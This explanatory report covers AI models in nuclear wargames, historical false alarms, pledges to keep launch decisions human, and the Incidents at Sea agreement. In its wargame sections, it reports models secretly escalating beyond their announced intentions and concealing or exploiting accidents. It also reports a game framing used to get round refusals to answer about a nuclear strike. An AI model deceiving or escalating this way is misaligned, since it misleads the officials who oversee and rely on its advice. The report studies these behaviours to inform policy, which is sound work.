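In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games (329 turns in all) as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose one of 30 steps on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which did not have to match what they had announced.

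| Model | Share of games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Share in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (two games, both through simulated accidents) |

At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95% of games. This figure probably overstates actual use, because the ladder ranks two kinds of threat above a tactical strike, and a model that only made such a threat still counts as having reached that level. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession, even when losing.

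GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

The rules rewarded escalation. Territory shifted towards whichever side acted more forcefully, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". A real president who gained territory this way would also have to govern a country that might be hit in return. The games are therefore better evidence of how models play when escalation is rewarded than of what they would advise a government.

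The differences between models are more informative, because all three played by the same rules. A headquarters that switched from one company's model to another's could get noticeably more aggressive advice without asking for it.

### One model, very different rates

Two studies from August 2026 allow a comparison of GPT-5.2's behaviour across different tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

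In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game between two invented nations. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

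| Test | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game that a launch wins | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than answers. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28). The rules and the wording probably explain most of the rest. Before applying any of these rates to a real staff, we would need to know which test most resembles the questions that staff would ask.

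The language in which a model writes its analysis can affect whether it launches. In Touchent's game, when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93%. With the same English prompt but the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The effect of asking a model to think before it answers therefore depends on what the model writes, and it is not always greater caution, although Elbaum and Panter's results might suggest that it is.

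A model can also give contradictory answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once won't see this, so it is worth asking several times and treating disagreement as a warning. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, would hide much of the disagreement without improving the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the most consistent answers in crises, also recommended nuclear use most often.

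The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias because they had no correct answers or human answers to compare it with. But if American officers use a model to play North Korea in an exercise, they may come to expect nuclear threats and be quicker to mistake a real accident for one.

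### Comparing models with people

Models' scores mean little without a human comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a simulated crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams in the same crisis. Neither the experts nor the models faced real stakes, but both had the same briefing and list of actions, which makes the comparison fair.

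GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, which is cautious, but they were also more likely to recommend a surge in weapons production later in the crisis.

The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they chose. An army that used these models to predict how a hawkish rival cabinet might react would have learned very little. Newer models may play such roles better, but the comparison would have to be repeated with them.

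Wargames can also test people who command automated forces. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organization RAND, describes one in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how autonomous their forces were. Letting weapons fire without human approval is a convincing signal because it gives up some control, but that loss of control also makes an accident more likely.

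RAND's researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This is their judgement, and a single exploratory game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. The game's lesson about speed applies only if real weapons are as fast and independent as those in the game. A later exercise on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, reported by Breaking Defense, looked at how to prevent collisions.

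### How models and experts handled accidents

Only two of the experiments with language models included accidents. In the second half of the crisis simulated by Lamparth and colleagues, an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. The players, who advise the US president, know that the weapon malfunctioned. Of the expert teams that had leaned towards de-escalation in the first half, 65% took an aggressive course after the accident. The comparable figures were 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, and those for the experts and GPT-4 overlap.

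It is hard to know how much of this aggression was a response to the accident. The weapon misfired in every game, so there were no accident-free games for comparison, and the players were also reacting to what China did next. The experiment covers only the side that caused the accident, so it cannot show whether a Chinese team would have believed that the weapon had misfired.

In Payne's games, whenever a player chose a step at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of raising that choice by one to three steps. Only that player learned that this was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Players were prompted to consider telling their rivals, but none did. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. Gemini, for example, planned to "leverage this 'madman' perception".

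The rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. But in the middle and upper parts of the escalation ladder, Claude went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its actions. If one action in ten was an accident, accidents explain at most about one in six of these cases, so a rival that assumed Claude acted deliberately would usually have been right. A government that often bluffs will find it harder to make others believe an honest explanation.

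Admitting an accident might not have helped in these games, because a player had no way to prove that it was an accident. Real governments can offer radar tracks or wreckage as evidence, or ground the unit responsible. But governments also sometimes stay silent after an accident, as India did for two days in 2022 after accidentally firing a missile into Pakistan.

Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament were accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and in the other a final warning, but the game raised both to all-out war. Both choices were so close to all-out war that an accident could turn them into it, and human leaders who try to stop just short of all-out war run the same risk.

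### Could a model slow a crisis down?

A model can compare a briefing with its sources in seconds and list innocent explanations that tired officers may not think of. One of Payne's scenarios included a warning that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude detected that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only "moderate with significant gaps". Claude opened by returning its forces to their original positions, and its opponent, Gemini, then de-escalated too. But when playing the same scenario against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

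Models can also suggest options they were not given. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In 40 of 136 answers, the models proposed something else, often diplomacy backed by pressure or cooperation with conditions attached. Only one proposal had a nuclear element. Most were close to an option already on the list, but 12 differed clearly from the model's usual answer. Eight of those were more restrained or cooperative, and four were more forceful. Fixed lists may therefore make models look slightly more aggressive than they would be in ordinary use.

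The main objection is that a model can identify a danger and then fail to account for it. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias it towards "worst-case interpretations", and later in the same scenario it chose multiple nuclear strikes. Having the model check claims and leaving the recommendation to people would be safer. Even then, automation bias could lead officers to believe the model if it wrongly told them that a real attack was an accident. The model should list the evidence that would distinguish an attack from an accident, such as whether more missiles are following or the other side has grounded its launch crews, rather than judge which has occurred.

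None of these experiments gave officers a model's advice and measured what they then decided. Researchers could test the effect of such advice by putting teams of officers through a simulated crisis that begins with a missile strike, which would be accidental for some teams and deliberate for others. Half the teams in each group would have a model to check claims. The model would be useful if the teams that had it recognized accidents more often without also mistaking attacks for accidents more often.

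## False nuclear alarms and the pledge to keep launch decisions human

Officers in charge of nuclear warning systems have already had to tell false alarms from attacks. American computers wrongly reported Soviet missile attacks in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported American launches in September 1983. None of these systems used machine learning. In each case, people recognized the alarm as false before either country launched weapons in response. Supporters of a pledge to keep launch decisions human often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm to be false.

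### Three alarms

| Date | What the machine reported | What contradicted it | Time people had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack | Satellites and radars had detected no launches | About six minutes before officers dismissed it |
| 3 June 1980 | Two missiles, then hundreds, with totals that kept changing | The sensors showed nothing, and command posts saw different numbers | A few minutes |
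| 26 September 1983 | One American missile, then four more | Five missiles were too few for a first strike, and ground radars never detected them | About five minutes for Petrov's first judgement, and roughly a quarter of an hour for the radars |

The 1979 alarm looked convincing because it came from a test scenario that engineers had designed to resemble a real attack. The scenario reached the computer running the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command. Accounts differ on whether someone loaded a training tape by mistake or a software test entered the live system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD later built a separate site for its tests.

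Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter within days to say how dangerous such an error was. American officials dismissed the complaint, although State Department adviser Marshall Shulman privately worried that they had become complacent about false alerts.

In 1980 a cheap computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD constantly tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip failed and turned some of the zeros into twos, and nothing in the system checked whether the numbers had changed on the way. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that there was no attack. The fault recurred three days later while engineers were looking for it.

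One of the American alarms woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at about 3 a.m. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounts that Brzezinski was told first of 220 missiles and then of 2,200. Just before he was due to phone Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

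The Soviet alarm came from Oko, a new satellite system that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the new system, and colleagues watching the satellite's images could not see any launch. He later said he had never been certain that the alarm was false.

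### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov had no authority to launch anything and decided only what to tell his superiors. If he had reported an attack, the General Staff and then the political leaders would still have had to act on it, and the ground radars would have shown no missiles. Kahn nevertheless calls him "the last line of defense", and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the machine.

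Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither country would even have considered a nuclear launch based on a single warning system. A government has an incentive to say this about its own nuclear forces, but the claim is consistent with both American alarms, which ended after officers checked one set of sensors against another.

Those checks may have been weaker than usual in September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Radar operators who had just heard that missiles were coming might have seen what they expected, as the crew of the Vincennes did five years later. Leaders who wanted to launch before the missiles landed would also have had to start deciding before radar could show whether the attack was real. Petrov therefore probably reduced the risk of war, but we can't know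 by how much, and the evidence doesn't show that he alone prevented one.

The long record of people correctly dismissing alarms is weaker evidence of human judgement than it seems. A Senate inquiry counted 147 American false alarms in the eighteen months to June 1980 that were serious enough to need evaluation, or about two a week. Because there were no real attacks, an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have been right every time.

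A second source of information and a few minutes to use it helped in all three cases. AI could help by comparing radar and satellite data faster than people can. It could also make the problem worse, because there are no real nuclear attacks to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks. The 1979 alarm was a simulated attack, so a model trained this way might have been very confident that it was real.

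### Hotlines, notices and risk reduction centres

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took about twelve hours to receive and decode an important message from Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link the following June. The original hotline used teleprinters because written messages are harder to mistranslate and give leaders time to think.

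The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that the Soviets would not think the planes were on their way to join the Arab-Israeli war.

In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war by accident. Each promised to:

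- keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized launches
- tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war
- tell the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could lead to war
- give notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country.

These duties did not fit the alarms of 1979 and 1980 well, because no weapon was in danger of exploding and there was no object in the sky. But Moscow could have misread the American response, in which fighters took off and bomber crews started their engines. Under a looser clause, each side was supposed to act in ways the other would not misinterpret during an unexplained nuclear incident. A specific duty to explain one's own sudden alert would have been more useful.

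Nuclear risk reduction centres opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, around the clock. This keeps the line working and the staff in practice. A notice must still reach the radar operators, however. In January 1995, Russian operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, although Norway had announced the launch weeks before.

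The treaties around these channels have since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that rebuilding the old treaty system is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", but that agreements on AI in nuclear forces may have better prospects than other nuclear or AI agreements. This is likely in part because they do not require equal arsenals. China has little reason to accept limits on warheads, since it has just over 600 and Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

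### Who has promised what

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in July 2022, in a working paper submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), that wording appeared in the first draft of an American declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the United States removed it before the launch in November because allies wanted "much more discussion". It returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text that more than 60 countries, including Pakistan but not China, endorsed at a summit on military AI.

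China had little to gain from pledging to keep nuclear launch decisions human, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024), because the United States had already made that commitment publicly and was offering nothing new in return. Even so, in November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees this as part of a growing consensus.

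In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The committee vote was about 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted the resolution soon afterwards. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had made a similar promise in 2022, so its vote is not evidence of a plan to automate launches, but it suggests that nuclear powers prefer to choose their own wording.

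### US-China talks at the end of 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings.

The two governments described the September agreement differently. China said that the countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The United States was more specific, announcing a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and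 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and suggests judging them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further, but his wording leaves the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would rule out the kind of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while the second might allow it. The second would probably also not cover an uncrewed boat that rams a patrol ship, although an accident that leads to war could easily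 start that small. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration gave no time frame. China's agreement to talks still matters because it has long resisted formal nuclear discussions. Prospects for wider rules look poor, since Trump and Xi disagreed that day over global AI regulation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

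### What "human control" leaves out

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes that decision from AI used elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications. A president could decide freely and still launch by mistake because a model had misread satellite data. The word "informing" in the 2022 working paper seems to cover such a model, so the older promise is stronger. The gap matters in practice because Yuan (2026), in a policy brief on Chinese views, describes interest in military AI that extends from nuclear command to decision-making in general.

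A weapons system can keep a human in the loop and still be dangerous. Perimeter, a Soviet system sometimes called the "dead hand", was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts of how it worked differ, but according to Kahn, it passed launch authority to junior officers when it lost contact with the leadership, and they still had to decide whether to launch. If so, Perimeter would have satisfied a promise that a human makes the final decision, but a false alarm combined with a communications failure could have left that decision to a few officers in a bunker.

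Automation bias is also a problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it is likely to be worst when people overestimate how well a new technology works. Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer would probably trust an AI system that had been right for ten years, as Patriot crews trusted their system in 2003.

The 2022 working paper's clause on decision time addresses false alarms better than its clause on human control. It calls for procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options. Governments could make this more concrete by promising never to launch on a warning from only one type of sensor, and by not counting two sensors as independent if the same AI model interprets both.

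An article in War on the Rocks argues that human oversight is not enough, because errors can spread unnoticed through a complex system, and proposes a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental launch. This would force governments to examine the whole system rather than just the last step. But the actual probability would be very hard to estimate. In an invented example, a false alarm has to get past three checks, each of which misses one in 100. If the checks fail independently, one false alarm in a million gets through. If a shared fault defeats all three checks once in 1,000 false alarms, about one in 1,000 gets through. Engineers who did not know about the shared fault would underestimate the risk about a thousandfold.

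No foreign inspector could easily confirm any of this. Missiles are visible from space, but the software that interprets a radar signal is not, and a state that let rivals examine that software would show them how to deceive it. An inspector who saw two officers at a console would not learn whether they ever disagree with the computer. Kahn argues that states would give up little by making the pledge because it writes down what nuclear powers already do. It is therefore easy to sign, but signing it changes little at first. The pledge would mainly help by making it harder for a government to justify automating a launch later.

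### Preventing a crisis and preparing for one

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates cooperation between the United States and China into governance, which makes a crisis caused by military AI less likely, and preparedness, which limits the harm if one happens. Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: something goes wrong or a government makes a risky choice, an AI-enabled system acts, the action does damage, and the other state responds. The response may involve more AI, which can also fail.

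Since nobody can calculate how likely each kind of crisis is, Sisson suggests two ways to choose what to work on first. The governments could count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to use. Sun Chenghao, one of two Chinese experts who respond to the proposal, would start with these but keep watching less mature systems, which may advance suddenly. Sun also warns that human control can shrink to "formal approval or symbolic oversight", and wants governments to be able to demonstrate that humans have real control.

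Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, responds with a list of measures. He does not sort them into Sisson's two groups, but most fit one better than the other:

| Measure | Main purpose | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A shared classification of AI failures and incidents | Both | Each side would have to discuss its own failures |
| Notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems | Prevention | An exercise can hide preparations for an attack |
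| A standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | Preparedness | The caller may not yet know what happened |
| Ways to verify that an official message or voice is not an AI fake | Preparedness | Both sides must set them up before a crisis |
| A promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command | Prevention | Software for spying can look like software for sabotage |

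Kahl also suggests that the United States and China exchange principles for testing military AI and require human authorization for any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime.

The promise about nuclear command addresses a danger described in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Members of a US-China dialogue warn there that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The promise would not help if the system had acted without its owner's approval. The owner would then need to call the other government at once. The 1971 agreement offers a model for the other side, since it required Washington and Moscow to report signs of interference with their warning systems.

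Preparedness is the better place to start, because most of it does not require inspecting anyone's software. Xiao Qian, the other Chinese respondent, thinks the two countries must first rebuild basic trust, but also wants official channels to stay open during a crisis. China has suspended military communications with the United States several times, and India did not use its hotline to Pakistan when it was needed in 2022. The new incident channel would be more likely to work in a crisis if both governments also used it for small failures, such as a stray drone or a failed test. The risk reduction centres have had a similar routine use since 1988, handling notices of missile tests.

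## The Incidents at Sea Agreement and a proposed version for autonomous systems

On 25 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how their ships and military aircraft should behave when they met outside territorial waters. It also gave the two navies a routine way to complain about each other's conduct, but it did not limit either side's forces. Several researchers want a similar agreement for drones and uncrewed ships, which the existing rules mostly do not cover.

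### Collisions and near misses before 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was turning its coastal navy into an ocean-going one, and the Vietnam War kept many American warships in the western Pacific, so the two fleets met more often. Ships bumped each other, aircraft made unsafe passes, and each side made threatening movements that the other could have taken for the start of an attack. The historian David Winkler lists some 250 hostile encounters with the forces of the Soviet Union or its clients between 1945 and 1972, according to a book review in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*.

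Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Negotiators needed only two rounds, in October 1971 and May 1972. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement at a summit in Moscow. Treaties on nuclear arms overshadowed it there.

### Distances, signals and complaints

The agreement requires ships to stay "well clear" of each other and to follow the international collision regulations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists its other main rules. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, and must not shine lights on its ships' bridges. Ships conducting surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Pilots must approach with "the greatest caution and prudence" and must not perform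 aerobatics over ships. Each side must give mariners three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. A 1973 protocol extended some of these protections to civilian ships.

None of these rules sets a fixed distance. Soviet negotiators wanted them to, but the US Navy refused, and the Soviets conceded on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. They still had not settled it 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

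Crews can signal their intentions with flags, lights or radio. The two navies also have a private list of signals. A crew using it first sends "Yankee Victor One", so the other crew knows to look up the signals that follow in that list.

The procedure for complaints may matter as much as the rules. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) instructs American crews to report a possible violation promptly and to send a detailed account within 15 working days, with positions, courses and preferably video. The Navy can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché soon after the incident. These exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", so an admiral can admit that a captain behaved badly without a foreign ministry having to defend the captain's conduct. Officers from both navies meet once a year to review the reports,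 including those about their own side.

The agreement does not cover some dangerous encounters. It covers submarines only on the surface, and *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. It also does not apply in territorial waters, so it probably did not cover a 1988 incident in the Black Sea that critics sometimes cite as a breach. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were sailing through waters the Soviet Union claimed as territorial.

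### Did incidents become rarer?

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become much less frequent than before the agreement, in a remark reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. An official's impression is weaker evidence than a yearly count, but counts depend on crews reporting incidents, and in 2022 the U.S. Navy told its crews that they were underreporting incidents with Russia.

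Incidents might have declined even without the agreement. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, which removed one reason for the fleets to operate close together, and Soviet crews presumably became better sailors as their navy gained experience on the open ocean. Better relations could also explain a decline in the 1970s, but they don't explain Lehman's remark, because by 1985 relations had been bad for years and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

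Twelve NATO members eventually signed incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow, according to European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian officers still met in Moscow to review their agreement in May 2021, Mccurdy (2021) reported in *U.S., Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea*. The delegations had drunk vodka together at the fortieth anniversary in 2012. By the fiftieth, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) predicted that there would be no toasts.

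In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler (2016) called Russian passes over an American destroyer and a barrel roll around a spy plane "rare hiccups". That description seems generous given that in February 2017 a Russian attack jet flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots. If the pilot had then turned towards the ship, the jet would have reached it in about 0.7 seconds. American captains have a duty to defend their ships against hostile intent, but nobody can judge intent in that time.

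A fixed distance would help here. To leave a crew ten seconds to react, a jet at 500 knots would have to stay about 2.6 kilometres away, while a boat at 30 knots could come within about 150 metres. The old American objection, that pilots might treat such a limit as permission to fly right up to it, is much weaker for uncrewed systems. A pilot can interpret "caution and prudence", but a programmer has to turn it into a number, and if two rivals secretly choose different numbers, each may find the other's drones threatening.

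### Why the American and Chinese rules have worked less well

The United States and China have several agreements on military encounters. A 1998 agreement set up regular consultations on safety at sea. In 2014 officers from more than 20 navies, including both of theirs, approved the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which is not legally binding but explains how ships should communicate when they meet. The two defence ministries signed their own rules for encounters that same year and added rules for aircraft in 2015.

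Dangerous encounters continued. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that American and Chinese warships have come within 40 metres of each other, and aircraft within 6 metres. Poor drafting of these texts is unlikely to be the main reason, since they borrow heavily from the same collision regulations as the 1972 agreement.

China claims much of the South China Sea, and the United States insists on its right to sail there. The Soviet Union and the United States, by contrast, both wanted their navies to have access to the world's oceans. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, published by UNCLOS Debate, argues against a US-China version of the 1972 agreement and calls the two countries' readings of the law of the sea irreconcilable. A rule about passing safely does little to restrain a captain ordered to make the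 other ship leave.

China may also find dangerous encounters useful, as Pottinger and Turpin argue. The former US submarine officer Thomas Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, likewise thinks Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage American operations near China. If they are right, China would lose leverage by making encounters safer.

Many of the vessels involved do not belong to a navy. Anthony and colleagues point out that coastguards and maritime militias, which include fishing boats that carry out tasks for the state, have not taken part in talks about naval risk. In February 2023 a Chinese coastguard ship pointed a laser at a Philippine coastguard vessel. Knowing the naval code would have been of little use to either crew, because neither ship belonged to a navy.

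There is some Chinese interest in confidence-building measures with the United States. In 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the People's Liberation Army called for such measures, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### The autonomous incidents proposal

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's 2021 paper on AI and stability. They compare autonomous weapons to the warships and privateers of earlier centuries, which sailed for months without new orders. European states governed those ships through prize law, which set rules on which vessels a captain could attack and how to treat their cargo and crews. Others could tell from a captain's actions whether he followed the rules. Similarly, a rival cannot read a drone's code but can observe its behavior.

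The best rules would be those that states harm themselves by breaking. For instance, an army that refuses to accept surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Prize law failed when states lost this kind of incentive to comply. In the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to follow the rules exposed itself to attack, so submarines began sinking ships without warning.

Lauren Kahn took up the idea two years later in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023), which concentrates on what happens after an accident. States would need an agreed way to decide who is responsible and a procedure that helps both governments avoid a fight.

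Shugart then worked out detailed provisions in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The existing texts have a basic gap in how they treat uncrewed ships. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew under military discipline, and the 2014 US-China rules rely on such definitions, so they appear to exclude uncrewed ships. Under the 2014 rules, crews should not shine lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but nothing in them covers blinding a drone's camera or jamming its control link. The collision regulations were written on the assumption that every ship has someone keeping a lookout.

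The three proposals together suggest these terms:

| Term | What it would require | Could a rival check it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Paint, lights or a radio signal that shows how autonomous a system is | The mark, but not whether it is true |
| Signalling | Radio frequencies on which crews can reach an uncrewed vessel or its operators | Yes, by calling |
| No blinding or jamming | Leaving navigation sensors and control links alone | Often |
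| Keep-out areas | No autonomous systems near airliner routes or in some disputed zones | Partly, since small craft are hard to find |
| Unarmed patrols | No weapons on uncrewed systems in areas that either side names during a crisis | Sometimes, by looking |
| "Shoot-second" | Armed systems fire only if someone fires at them | Not until it matters |
| Notice of malfunction | A warning when the owner has lost control | Partly, from how the system moves |
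| Responsibility | The owner answers for what the system does | Only if the owner is known |

A requirement to mark autonomous systems is one of the weakest terms. The difference between a remotely piloted boat and an autonomous one is mostly software, and a single boat can switch from one to the other when jamming cuts its link. A navy could also lie about which boats are autonomous. Shugart therefore wrote rules for all uncrewed systems and emphasized what others can observe, such as position, speed, lights and radio calls. A captain who meets an uncrewed boat mainly needs to know whether it will turn away, and a rule can require it to do so whether a person or software is steering.

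Two fleets that both follow a "shoot-second" rule should never start a fight, but the rule fails if a boat's software misreads warning shots as an attack, as in the border-patrol example of Simmons-Edler and colleagues. It would be safer for an uncrewed boat to retreat when fired upon and leave any response to people, although a navy would lose more boats that way.

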